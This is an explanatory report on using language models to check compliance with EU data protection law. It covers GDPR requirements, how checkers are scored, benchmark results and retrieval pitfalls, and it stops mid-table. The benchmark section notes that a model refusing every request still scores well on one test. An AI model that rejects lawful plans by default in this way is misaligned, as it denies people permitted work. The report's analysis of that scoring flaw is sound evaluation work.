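# Can language models reliably judge compliance with data protection law?

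## What a data protection judgment requires and how checkers are scored

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. The European Union's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). It requires organisations to give people certain information, sign certain contracts, write certain assessments and, above all, handle data only in ways the law permits. Lawyers, companies' own data protection officers and public authorities judge whether organisations comply. A language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes replies to written requests) can now produce such a judgment in seconds. How much weight that judgment deserves depends on what the model had to judge and how researchers score its answers.

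### The law in outline

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being, such as a name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier. Processing covers almost anything done with that data, including collecting, storing, consulting, combining, passing on and erasing it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and most duties fall on it. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, as a mailing company does for a shop that sends out newsletters. These roles depend on what each party does, whatever the contract calls them. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts to determine the purposes and means counts as a controller for that processing. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor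 their behaviour there.

Under the principles in Article 5, an organisation must use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect them for specified purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways (purpose limitation), hold no more than those purposes need (data minimisation), keep them accurate, keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation), and secure them. The article's second paragraph adds accountability, which means the controller is responsible for complying with these principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. Much of the paperwork in data protection exists because of that duty, and a checker's favourable verdict does not relieve the controller of it.

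Processing also needs a legal basis, and Article 6 offers six:

- the person's consent;
- a contract with the person;
- a legal obligation on the controller;
- the protection of somebody's vital interests;
- a public task;
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests or rights override them.

Every legal basis in Article 6 of the GDPR except consent applies only where the processing is "necessary" for the purpose that basis names. Article 9 prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

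When a controller collects data directly from someone, Article 13 requires it to give that person, at that moment, the information listed in twelve lettered points. These include who the controller is and how to reach it, the purposes and legal basis, the recipients, any planned transfer outside the EU, the storage period, and the person's rights, including the right to complain to an authority. Most organisations put all this in a privacy policy. Article 14 covers data obtained from elsewhere. It adds the categories of data and their source to the list, and gives the controller at most one month to inform the person. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

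Article 28 requires a controller that uses a processor to have a contract covering the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data, the people concerned, and the controller's rights and obligations. The contract must also contain eight undertakings by the processor, for instance to act only on the controller's documented instructions, to delete or return the data at the end, and to allow audits. Where processing is likely to create a high risk to people, as with health data on a large scale, Article 35 requires the controller to carry out an impact assessment beforehand. The assessment must contain at least a systematic description of the processing, an assessment of its necessity and proportionality, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures against those risks.

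These are the articles as the EU adopted them, and some may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a notice of 21 October, announced the member states' common position on amendments that would simplify the rules. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means removing whatever links data to a person and storing it separately. The Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

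### Four questions inside one word

The word "compliance" covers four separate questions. Does the document contain the required statement? Is the statement adequate, meaning specific and clear enough to inform the reader? Does it accurately describe what the organisation does? Is that practice lawful?

The answers can easily differ. For example, the table compares sentences from the privacy policy of Trolley, an invented grocery delivery app, with what the app does.

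| Trolley's policy | Trolley's conduct | Present? | Adequate? | True? | Practice lawful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about couriers | Gives addresses to a courier firm, which delivers the orders | No | – | – | Very probably |
| "We keep order data for as long as we need them." | Deletes order data after two years, when the last refund claims expire | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
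| "With your consent, we use your location to estimate delivery times, and share it with nobody." | Also sells the location data to an advertising broker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "We copy your phone's contact list and keep it for ten years, based on our legitimate interest in market research." | Does exactly that | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly not |

Somebody who only ticks off required statements would fault Trolley for not mentioning the courier and pass everything else. That omission does breach Article 13, but giving the courier the address is the most harmless practice in the table. Even a careful lawyer who had only the policy to read would pass the location sentence, because only the app's network traffic or a contract with the broker could reveal the sale. Trolley is open about its use of the contact list, but the practice still fails because the people on the list never dealt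 with Trolley and their interests weigh heavily against market research.

Each question therefore requires different material. Checking presence requires the document and a list of what it should contain. Checking adequacy also requires a view of how specific the document must be. Checking truth requires someone to look at systems, contracts or staff behaviour, and judging lawfulness requires all those facts plus a legal argument. A checker given only a privacy policy can judge presence and attempt to judge adequacy. On lawfulness, it can at most say whether the practice would be lawful if the policy describes it correctly.

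Even checking whether a policy includes the required information can depend on facts outside the document, because several points in Article 13 apply only in some cases. One is the contact details of the data protection officer, an expert whom certain organisations must appoint. Under Article 37, a private company needs one if its core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale use of sensitive data. If Trolley's core business is tracking a million shoppers, its policy is defective without an officer's contact details, but the same policy may be fine for a village butcher with an order form.

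### Fixed requirements, open standards and who decides

Some duties leave almost no room for argument. Article 13(1)(a) requires the controller's identity and contact details, and a policy either contains them or doesn't. A processing contract must be in writing, which includes electronic form. Other provisions set open standards that must be applied case by case, such as data "limited to what is necessary", "clear and plain language" and "appropriate" security measures. The legitimate-interests basis in Article 6(1)(f) combines three open standards. The controller or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's interests, rights and freedoms must not override it, with particular attention to children. Trolley has a legitimate interest in stopping fraud with stolen cards, but competent lawyers can disagree about whether it needs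 each customer's full order history for that or only the last month of payments.

Many rules combine fixed and open elements. After a data breach, the controller must notify the authority within 72 hours, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The time elapsed can be measured, but assessing the risk takes judgment. Article 8 sets 16 as the age from which a child can consent alone to an online service's use of data, but lets each member state lower it to 13, so the correct answer depends on the country. Anyone can check whether an impact assessment has a section on necessity, but whether its reasoning is sound is open to judgment. A checker's average score over such rules depends heavily on the proportion of fixed to open items, and a high average on mostly fixed items is weak evidence about its performance on open ones.

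Supervisory authorities and courts decide whether a company has complied with the GDPR, and neither a lawyer's opinion nor a model's verdict is legally binding. Every member state has at least one supervisory authority, an independent public body that enforces the GDPR. Article 58 gives it the power to demand information, to obtain access to data, equipment and premises, and then to reprimand, order changes, ban processing or impose a fine. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the principles or of the duty to inform, and half that for breaches of the rules on processing contracts and impact assessments. People can complain to an authority or take the controller to court, and a company can challenge an authority's decision in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the GDPR means.

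Expert authorities with full access to the facts also sometimes disagree about the same case, and the GDPR has a procedure for resolving these disputes. In a cross-border case, one authority leads and sends a draft decision to the others, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities sit together and can issue a binding decision.

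Each year the EDPB picks one subject for a coordinated enforcement action, and for the fifth, in 2026, it chose the transparency and information duties under Articles 12 to 14. According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), a notice of 19 March, 25 authorities would contact controllers in different sectors, some opening enforcement actions and others gathering facts and possibly following up. They planned to compare findings in the second half of the year and combine them in one report. Luxembourg's part was a questionnaire to several organisations (CNPD, *Launch of a survey on transparency and information obligations*, 2026). Malta's authority also planned a questionnaire, for controllers across the private sector (IDPC, *Launch of Coordinated Enforcement Framework 2026*). For 2027 the EDPB (2026) has picked automated decisions in recruitment, including AI tools that screen candidates.

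A questionnaire collects the controller's own account. This helps an authority judge presence and adequacy, but it helps with truth only as far as firms answer candidly. A questionnaire also covers only the firms that receive it. An authority that wanted to check every privacy policy in a sector would need some kind of automated checker, as would a company with thousands of supplier contracts to review.

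### Putting the question to a model

To use a language model as a checker, a developer writes a program that converts the policy or contract to plain text and builds a prompt, the written request sent to the model. A typical prompt contains an instruction (decide whether this policy gives a storage period), all or part of the document, the wording of the relevant article, and the form the answer should take, perhaps one word followed by a supporting quotation from the document. The developer can choose the legal wording in advance or use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of legal texts for passages that fit the question and adds them to the prompt. With no legal text in the prompt, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The program extracts the verdict from the model's written reply.

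The wording of the question and the answers the prompt permits both affect what a verdict means. "Does Trolley's policy comply with the GDPR?" combines the four questions and leaves the model to guess which of them matters. "Does the policy give a storage period, or the criteria for determining it?" is close to a fixed requirement, and a person can check the answer in a minute. If the prompt allows only "compliant" and "non-compliant", the model has to pick one for Trolley's location sentence, even though the policy alone cannot settle the matter. Without "cannot tell" and "not applicable" as options, the model gives verdicts even where it has no basis for one.

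The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, because most systems choose each next word partly at random. Some developers run the prompt several times and take the majority answer. Others ask the model to state its confidence, which is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence closely matches how often it is right.

### Scoring the answers

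Researchers score a checker on documents with reference labels, which are the answers they treat as correct. These labels usually come from human experts or from past decisions by authorities. Researchers then count how often the checker's answers match the labels, and the same checker can look excellent or poor depending on how they count.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 privacy policies lack a required item, such as the storage period, and a checker is right about 90% of the policies that lack it and 90% of those that include it. The checker flags 90 of the 100 defective policies and misses 10. It passes 810 of the 900 sound policies and wrongly flags the other 90.

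| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item missing | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Item present | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 900 of 1,000, or 90%. That sounds good until one notices that a program which passes every policy unread also scores 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 90 of 180, or 50%. Recall is the share of real defects that the checker flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which sits nearer to the lower of the two:

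F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 / 1.4 ≈ 0.64

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, in this case the checker and the reference labels, after removing what chance alone would produce. The checker flags 18% of policies and the labels mark 10% as defective. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would agree on a defect in 0.18 × 0.10 = 1.8% of cases and on a sound policy in 0.82 × 0.90 = 73.8%, which makes 75.6% by luck. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the checker fills:

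kappa = (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) ≈ 0.59

The program that passes everything gets a kappa of zero.

Precision is so much lower than recall because defects are rare in this collection. The share of defective documents is the base rate. Write b for it, r for recall and s for the share of sound documents that the checker rightly passes. Then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

The next table keeps r and s at 90% and changes only the number of defective policies among the 1,000.

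| Defective policies | Flags | False flags | Defects missed | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 180 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 108 | 99 | 1 | 90% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The checker is the same in each row. A researcher who tests it on a balanced set, half defective and half sound, will report the figures in the top row, while a company that runs it on its suppliers' policies may get those in the bottom row. To reach 90% precision with 100 defective policies and the same recall, the checker would have to cut its false alarm rate on sound policies from 10% to about 1.1%.

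A pass, by contrast, is correct almost 99% of the time in the middle row, where 810 of the 820 policies that pass have no defect. Whether the 10 missed defects matter more than the 90 false alarms depends on the user. An authority that sent a warning letter for every flag would wrongly warn 90 firms, while a company that had a lawyer read each flagged contract would lose some hours of the lawyer's time.

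An F1 score also depends on which outcome counts as a positive, which the score alone doesn't show. The calculation above counts missing statements as positives, but many tests count the statements that are present. Scored that way on the same 1,000 verdicts, the checker finds 810 of 900 statements and wrongly reports 10 that are missing, so precision is 99%, recall 90% and F1 0.94. Someone looking for breaches needs the F1 for finding gaps, which is 0.64 on the same verdicts.

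Errors also add up across items. Article 13 has twelve lettered points. If a checker correctly passes 90% of compliant items and its mistakes are independent, a fully compliant policy has only a 28% chance (0.9 to the twelfth power) of passing all twelve. Real mistakes tend to cluster in badly written policies, which reduces the effect, but a checker can still score well per item and poorly per document.

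All of these measures treat the reference labels as correct. This is harmless for a fact such as the controller's name, but the label for an open standard records one expert's view or a panel's compromise. A mismatch may then mean that the checker erred or that the question has two defensible answers. Careful researchers therefore have two experts label the same documents independently and report the kappa between them. If two lawyers reach a kappa of only 0.6 on whether storage statements are specific enough, a checker that scores 0.59 against one of them agrees with that lawyer about as well as the other lawyer does.

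## Whether models know the current law

The easiest way to find out how much law a model learned in training is to set it the exams that human professionals sit.

### Professional exams

*Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) tested ten models in August 2025 on four sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which certifies people who handle data protection for companies. The exams cover US privacy law (CIPP/US), running a privacy programme (CIPM), privacy technology (CIPT) and AI governance (AIGP). The first three have 90 multiple-choice questions each. The researchers scored the AI governance exam on 99 questions, after dropping one that required candidates to put items in order. The models had no search tools or reference material. They picked one of four answers to each question and added a short justification, which was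 not scored.

The four exams did not include CIPP/E, the IAPP's exam on European law, which the paper leaves to future work. The researchers gave every model a prompt that lists the GDPR as an example of a US privacy law.

| Model | US law | Programme | Technology | AI governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
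| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 91% | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 58% | 67% | 73% |

The exact pass mark is unknown because the IAPP does not disclose how it converts correct answers into a weighted 500-point scale, on which candidates need 300. One estimate in the paper is that 85% correct is enough, whichever questions a candidate gets right. The other is that the pass mark is between 66% and 83%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pass all four exams on either estimate, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, fails at least two. No human candidates took part, so the comparison with people depends entirely on the pass mark.

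The paper also breaks the three privacy exams down by topic, and some of the topic counts do not add up to the scores above. GPT-5's correct answers by topic add up to 78 on the US law exam, against a reported total of 84, and to 67 on the technology exam, against a reported 81. If the topic counts are right, GPT-5 scored 87% and 74%, and 74% is only a possible pass. On the US law exam, most models did worst on state privacy law, where none got more than 11 of 14 questions right. State law is also the part of US privacy law that has changed most in recent years.

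Guessing inflates these scores a little. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. Then:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 90% corresponds to knowing about 87% of the answers, and Llama's 63% to knowing about 51%.

### What a multiple-choice question gives away

An exam question about Trolley, the invented grocery app, might describe an online grocer that passes customers' addresses to a courier firm, which delivers on the grocer's instructions, and ask what the grocer's privacy policy must contain. The options are nothing, because the courier is only a processor; the recipients of the data or their categories; the full contract with the courier; or a statement that every customer has consented in writing. The second is correct, because a processor counts as a recipient under Article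 4 of the GDPR.

The person who wrote that multiple-choice question has already done most of a lawyer's work. They have established that a courier exists and acts on instructions, identified transparency as the issue, and narrowed the possible answers to four, one of which is correct. Somebody reviewing the real Trolley gets a long policy that never mentions couriers, and has to think of asking how the groceries reach the door. The reviewer also doesn't know how many other defects, if any, are in the file.

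The format also limits what an examiner can ask, because each question needs one best answer. The open standards of the GDPR, such as whether a use of data is "necessary", can appear only in questions that competent lawyers would all answer the same way. A high exam score is therefore good evidence that a model can recall rules once somebody has named the issue, but it is little help in judging whether the model would have found the issue itself.

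### Open questions graded by other models

In 2023, Guha and colleagues moved legal testing beyond exams with LegalBench, a set of 162 tasks that cover six types of legal reasoning and follow American legal doctrine. GPT-4 ranked first among the 20 models they tested. Uenal (2026) notes in *Swiss-Bench SBP-002* that the models had the most trouble recalling rules and interpreting text.

Uenal's own benchmark is closer to compliance work. It contains 395 questions in German, French and Italian on Swiss financial regulation, federal law (including the data protection act) and public audit rules. In March 2026 he tested ten models on them without retrieval, and the models had to write out their answers. The best, Qwen 3.5 Plus, got 38.2% fully correct, and the worst, Mistral Large 3, got 12.9%. The selection was already slightly dated. It included GPT-4o, from 2024, but not GPT-5.4 or Claude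 Opus 4.5, which were left out because of cost and timing.

| Task | Questions | Average of ten models | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating legal text | 30 | 72% | 87% |
| Analysing a case | 35 | 69% | 94% |
| Telling Swiss law from similar foreign law | 58 | 40% | 69% |
| Interpreting statutes | 46 | 13% | 30% |
| Spotting false legal claims | 63 | 8% | 30% |
| Answering questions about regulations | 104 | 8% | 14% |
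| Finding compliance gaps | 59 | 6% | 17% |

The models did worst at finding gaps between a firm's practice and its duties, which is a compliance checker's job. The case analysis results are less encouraging than they look because the models only had to choose between approving and dismissing, so random guessing would be right half the time.

How far to trust these percentages depends on the grading. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B) compared each answer with a reference answer that Uenal had written, and the majority decided. Each judge gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for legal accuracy (A), for citations (C) and for completeness (K), and a formula combined them:

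S = 0.5 × A + 0.3 × C + 0.2 × K

An answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.8. An answer with only half marks for legal accuracy can score at most 0.75, so a correct answer must get the law entirely right. An answer that gets the law right and has full coverage but cites the wrong provision scores 0.7 and counts as partly correct. This standard is strict but sensible for legal advice. Uenal did not test other thresholds, which would have changed the percentages.

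On 30 trial questions, the judges agreed moderately with one another (average weighted kappa 0.605), and most of their disagreements were over whether an answer was partly correct or incorrect. A Swiss lawyer checked 100 of the reference answers, all in German, and found no legal errors, but rated 27 only partly correct, mostly because they lacked page references or did not distinguish clearly enough between Swiss and German law. The lawyer did not grade the models' answers, and no human took the test. Two of the judges were also tested as candidates, and GPT-4o answered only 16.5% of the questions correctly. Judging an answer against a reference is much easier than answering the question, but a weak judge can still miss a correct answer in unfamiliar wording.

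The best model reached 64% on the federal law questions, which include data protection, and 22% on financial regulation. Uenal suggests that training data contain much more about federal statutes than about regulators' circulars. If so, models should do better on the GDPR than on most of this benchmark, because lawyers have published a great deal about the GDPR.

### Noticing that a request is unlawful

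Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, tested newer models in a different way. They wrote 4,435 requests that conceal a legal problem under Chinese or EU law, 1,014 of them about privacy, with software generating the requests and legal experts correcting them. In one example a food-delivery platform wants to use face-payment logs to predict customers' health or beliefs and sell them a premium service. Every request comes with points a good answer must include and things it must not contain. Zhang and colleagues gave 24 models at most 200 words per answer and computed:

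score = 100 × (0.6 × share of required points made + 0.4 × share of forbidden content avoided)

A model that replies "I can't help with that" earns 40 points without recognising anything. GPT-5.5 scored 79.34, GPT-5.4 78.50 and Claude Opus 4.8 72.91. The best open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, scored 59.32. GPT-5.5's reported score does not match its two published components, 86.19 and 97.41, which give 90.7 under the formula. The components for the other leading models do produce their reported scores.

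Three legal experts answered a 2% sample, roughly 90 requests, with no tools. They averaged 72.77, below the three best models. But on privacy they scored between 91 and 93, depending on the type of request, while no model scored above 84.5. Questions on public morals and values lowered the experts' overall average, because there they made exactly a third of the required points in every category. The experts were told to explain their answers briefly, so the low score there may reflect short answers more than missed risks. The models' scores cover the whole set and the experts' only the sample, so small differences between them are meaningless.

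A model graded all of this. Zhang and colleagues compared its scores with a human's on 36 answers and found a weighted kappa of 0.79. A legal expert wrote those answers, so the check does not show how well the grader handles text written by models.

The benchmark measures whether a model notices problems in what a user wants to do. That is useful in a company assistant, but a compliance checker must also recognise lawful conduct. In all four examples printed in the paper, the reference answer starts by rejecting the request. A model that objects to everything would do well on requests like these, so they don't show how many lawful plans a model would reject. When most of a company's practices are lawful, precision depends mainly on that number. Benchmarks built from real GDPR cases come closer to the task, and a later section covers them.

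### Invented and misdescribed authority

A legal answer usually rests on a citation, and models get citations wrong by citing a judgment or article that does not exist, or by citing a real one for a rule it does not contain. Anyone with access to a legal database can catch an invented judgment in a minute, but catching a misdescribed one requires reading it.

Companies that sell legal research tools promised that retrieval would solve this problem. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested that promise on about 200 questions of US law, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools with retrieval hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without it, which did so in about 43% of answers, but Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each still hallucinated in about 17% and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%. These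 are 2024 products running on models that are now several generations old, so the rates should not be read as those of a tool bought today.

The 2026 benchmarks test only indirectly whether models know the current law. Models without retrieval did poorly on Uenal's false-claim questions, which test whether a model catches plausible legal errors planted by someone else. Qwen 3.5 Plus was correct on 30% of them and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash on none. On a sample of 190 requests, Zhang and colleagues asked models that had spotted a problem to name the laws behind their answer. They counted how many of the right laws a model named, ignored article numbers and did not deduct for extra laws, so a model lost nothing by guessing.

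### What has changed since September 2025

A model's training data end at some date, and the law can change after that. The wording of the GDPR has stayed the same since 2016, but court rulings have changed how it applies.

*EDPS v SRB*, decided by the Court of Justice on 4 September 2025, concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017 the SRB sold the failing Spanish bank Banco Popular to Banco Santander. It then collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Its privacy statement did not mention Deloitte, and several people complained. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority for EU institutions, found a breach. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that finding in April 2023 because the EDPS had not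 examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. For a recipient, this depends on whether it has means it could reasonably use to identify the people. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data falls on the organisation that collects the data, and whether the duty applies is judged at the time of collection and from that organisation's point of view. The SRB could identify the authors, so it had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

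Suppose Trolley sends order histories under code numbers to an analytics firm that has no key to identify the customers. A model that learned the rule that pseudonymised data are always personal data would conclude that the firm has full GDPR duties, which may be wrong. A model that learned the General Court's reasoning might wrongly conclude that Trolley need not tell customers about the firm. A model needs to know the 2025 ruling to get both questions right.

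The second ruling changes who counts as a controller. On 2 December 2025 the Court decided a case against Russmedia, the operator of a Romanian advertising site where somebody had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Gibson Dunn's *European Data Privacy Newsletter* (2026) reports that a hosting provider can be a joint controller with the advertiser if it exerts decisive influence over the processing for its own purposes, and that it cannot avoid the GDPR by relying on the liability exemption for neutral intermediaries. Under the ruling, the operator may also have to verify the advertiser's identity where advertisements contain sensitive data.

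An out-of-date answer here can make the verdict wrong even if every later step is correct. A checker that classifies a marketplace as a neutral host will not look for the arrangement that Article 26 requires between joint controllers, or for checks before publication.

Some changes are law but do not apply yet. Gibson Dunn also reports Regulation 2025/2518, which sets procedural rules for cross-border GDPR enforcement. The EU published it on 12 December 2025, and it entered into force 20 days later but will not apply until 15 months after that, in spring 2027. A model asked about those procedures in December 2026 must know that the regulation exists but does not apply yet.

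The amendments to the GDPR itself are a proposal. *Possible Overlaps Between Different Legal Acts in the Field of Digital Legislation* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), written for the European Parliament, analyses the Digital Omnibus package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. According to White, the Commission wanted to amend Article 4(1) so that data would not necessarily be personal even if they could be used to identify somebody. Member states opposed this from February 2026, as did the EDPB and the EDPS, and the position the Council agreed in October leaves the definition unchanged. The Council's position would add safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data for biometric verification and for training AI models.

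Parliament has no position yet, and the final negotiations cannot begin without one. The campaign group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments that members have tabled on the GDPR and the e-privacy rules. LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) shows that a coalition was still appealing to legislators on 19 November. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions inside the EPP, its largest group. None of the proposed amendments to the GDPR was law as of that date, so a checker should apply the existing text.

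A model could easily get the current law wrong. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) points out that the Commission split its Digital Omnibus package, and that the part amending the EU's AI Act has already passed. A model that has read "the Omnibus was adopted" in one article and a description of the proposed new definition of personal data in another can wrongly conclude that the new definition is law.

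### How retrieval can bring in the wrong rule

Retrieval should fix outdated knowledge, since a developer can add a new judgment to the collection the day it appears, but each step between the collection and the answer can still go wrong. In the earlier example, a model might be asked whether Trolley's privacy policy must mention the analytics firm.

The software can only find documents that are in the collection. A collection last updated in the summer of 2025 contains the General Court's 2023 judgment but not *EDPS v SRB*, the ruling that set it aside. Most retrieval systems return the closest passages they have, however poor the match, so the model receives the old judgment with no sign that a better source is missing. Even if the collection is up to date, a search limited to GDPR cases may leave out *EDPS v SRB*, because the ruling formally interprets Regulation 2018/1725, the EU institutions'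 counterpart to the GDPR.

Before searching, the software cuts documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A note that a higher court later set a judgment aside is usually at the top of the document or in a separate database field. The search then returns the court's reasoning without the note, and the judgment appears to still be valid. Likewise, if a cut separates a rule from its exception, the rule appears to have no exception.

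The software then ranks the passages by how similar they are to the question, typically by turning both into lists of numbers and comparing them. Similarity depends on subject and wording, not on which court is higher or which judgment is later. The 2023 and 2025 judgments concern the same comments and the same consultancy, so they score about equally. If the system passes only the top five passages to the model, all five can come from the two years of law-firm commentary on the first judgment. Foreign law causes a similar problem. The UK kept a near-copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it, so a passage of British guidance may match a question about Trolley's duties in France almost word for word. Uenal's models, which had no retrieval, could tell Swiss law from similar foreign law in only 40% of cases on average.

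Finally, the model has to read the passages it received. If they conflict, it must work out that the Court of Justice outranks the General Court and that the 2025 judgment is the later one. It can do this only if the passages include the court and the date. It may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the passages. If it then cites the 2023 judgment, the citation is real, the link works and the quotation is accurate, so a user who checks only whether the source exists will not notice the mistake.

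Developers can reduce these errors by storing the court, date and current status with each passage. They can also put the relevant article directly in the prompt, which removes the need for any search in a narrow task such as the Article 13 list.

To test whether a model follows a change in the law, a researcher can give it the same facts twice, once dated before the change and once after, and see whether the answer changes. Trolley's coded order histories could be used to test the September 2025 change. Work of this kind on amended Indian contract law found that models made confident errors (see the section on confidence). The exam study and the two 2026 benchmarks do not report separate scores for questions whose answers had recently changed. Their answer keys can also become outdated. Witherspoon and colleagues bought their exams in April 2025, and Uenal warns that amendments and new judgments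 can make reference answers wrong. A model that applies a new ruling correctly may then be marked wrong.

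## Finding required statements in privacy policies

A model can correctly list every requirement in Article 13 and still miss a required statement deep in a long policy. Researchers have been trying to automate the search for these statements for more than a decade.

### From a web page to a list of gaps

Suppose an authority wants to know whether Trolley's policy contains everything Article 13 requires. A program downloads the page, extracts the text, splits it into passages and compares each passage with a list of required statements. It then combines the matches for the whole policy and reports every required statement without a match as a gap.

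Downloading the policies already goes wrong fairly often. In *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies*, Cory, Raschke and colleagues (2025) started from 2.4 million live app pages in Google's app store and found about 1.46 million distinct policy addresses. They kept 703,791 English-language policies after removing duplicates, other languages and documents that were not privacy policies. Some addresses led to an error page or a general landing page. A checker that did not remove these pages would report a landing page as a policy with every required statement missing.

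Extraction separates the policy from the menus, footers and scripts around it. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (Alashwali and Alhuzali, 2026) studied Saudi online shops using an extraction program that could not read policies in PDF files, in pop-up windows, or loaded by a script after the page opens. One shop's page looked blank in the browser although its code contained a policy. The researchers corrected these cases by hand before running a model, so the model's scores don't reflect the extraction errors. A company that checked thousands of suppliers without anyone looking at the pages would get wrong reports for such policies, however good its model was.

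A model can locate a phrase more precisely when a policy is split into short passages, but a sentence like "You can ask us to delete it" means little without the heading above it. Cory and colleagues therefore attached the relevant headings to each passage and, for a table cell, its row and column headers. Newer models can also avoid the problem by reading a whole policy at once.

The last step, combining the matches, can hide a real gap. The 200 policies that Cory and colleagues tested contained 20,381 passages, or about 100 each. Suppose Trolley's policy gives no storage period, and the model wrongly sees one in 1% of passages. The chance of at least one false match in 100 passages is:

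1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

In those cases the program marks the storage period as present, and the report omits the gap. Repetition reduces the opposite mistake, which is missing a statement that is there. If a policy mentions the right to erasure in three places and the model recognises each mention 78% of the time, it misses all three only about 1% of the time. A program that matches passage by passage therefore tends to find the statements a policy contains but overlook the absence of others, unless something checks each match a second time.

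### Tools from before language models

Early programs learned from policies that people had labelled by hand. The best-known dataset is OPP-115, which Wilson and colleagues published in 2016. Ten annotators marked the data practices described in 115 website policies, using categories such as collection by the company and sharing with third parties. Researchers trained and tested programs on OPP-115 for years, although it predates the GDPR and its categories do not match the list in Article 13.

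In 2018 Harkous and colleagues built Polisis, a set of neural networks that sort the passages of a policy into categories so that users can search the policy or ask questions about it. In 2019 Andow and colleagues built PolicyLint, which looks for contradictions. It reduces a sentence to an actor, a type of data, and what the actor does or does not do with that data. For example, a statement that a company collects no personal information contradicts a statement elsewhere in the policy that it collects email addresses, because an email address is personal information. Andow and colleagues later extended this method to compare policies with the behaviour of apps (see the section on comparing documents with what systems do).

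Two later tools address the GDPR directly. AutoCompliance (Liu and colleagues, 2021) learned from labelled sentences to recognise the statements that Article 13 requires. PolicyChecker (Xiang, Pei and Yue, 2023) uses rules about sentence grammar to find those that Articles 13 and 14 require. It also separates statements that every policy needs, such as the controller's identity, from those needed only in some circumstances, such as the recipients when a company shares data.

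All of these tools depend on wording that their makers anticipated, so they miss sentences that resemble none of the training examples or fit none of the rules.

### Six tools against two models

Aryal, Saha and colleagues tested whether language models could replace earlier software for analyzing privacy policies in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (July 2026). They searched 97 papers from 2018 to 2023, found 27 that presented a tool, and kept the six tools that would run on a laptop and accept policies the researchers supplied. They compared these with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest public models in January 2026. The test set was the policies of ten top free apps on Google Play, including ChatGPT, TikTok, WhatsApp and Temu, with 52,601 words in total.

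The researchers gave each model two prompts for every task. The short prompt contained only the task and the output format, as someone without legal training might write it. The detailed prompt added definitions and rules from the description of the older tool, including the requirements of the GDPR articles. The researchers did no further training and set the models' randomness to its minimum. They worked out the correct answers for the two GDPR tasks by hand.

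| | Article 13: precision | Recall | F1 | Articles 13 and 14: precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older tool | 59% | 40% | 48% | 73.3% | 83.9% | 68.7% |
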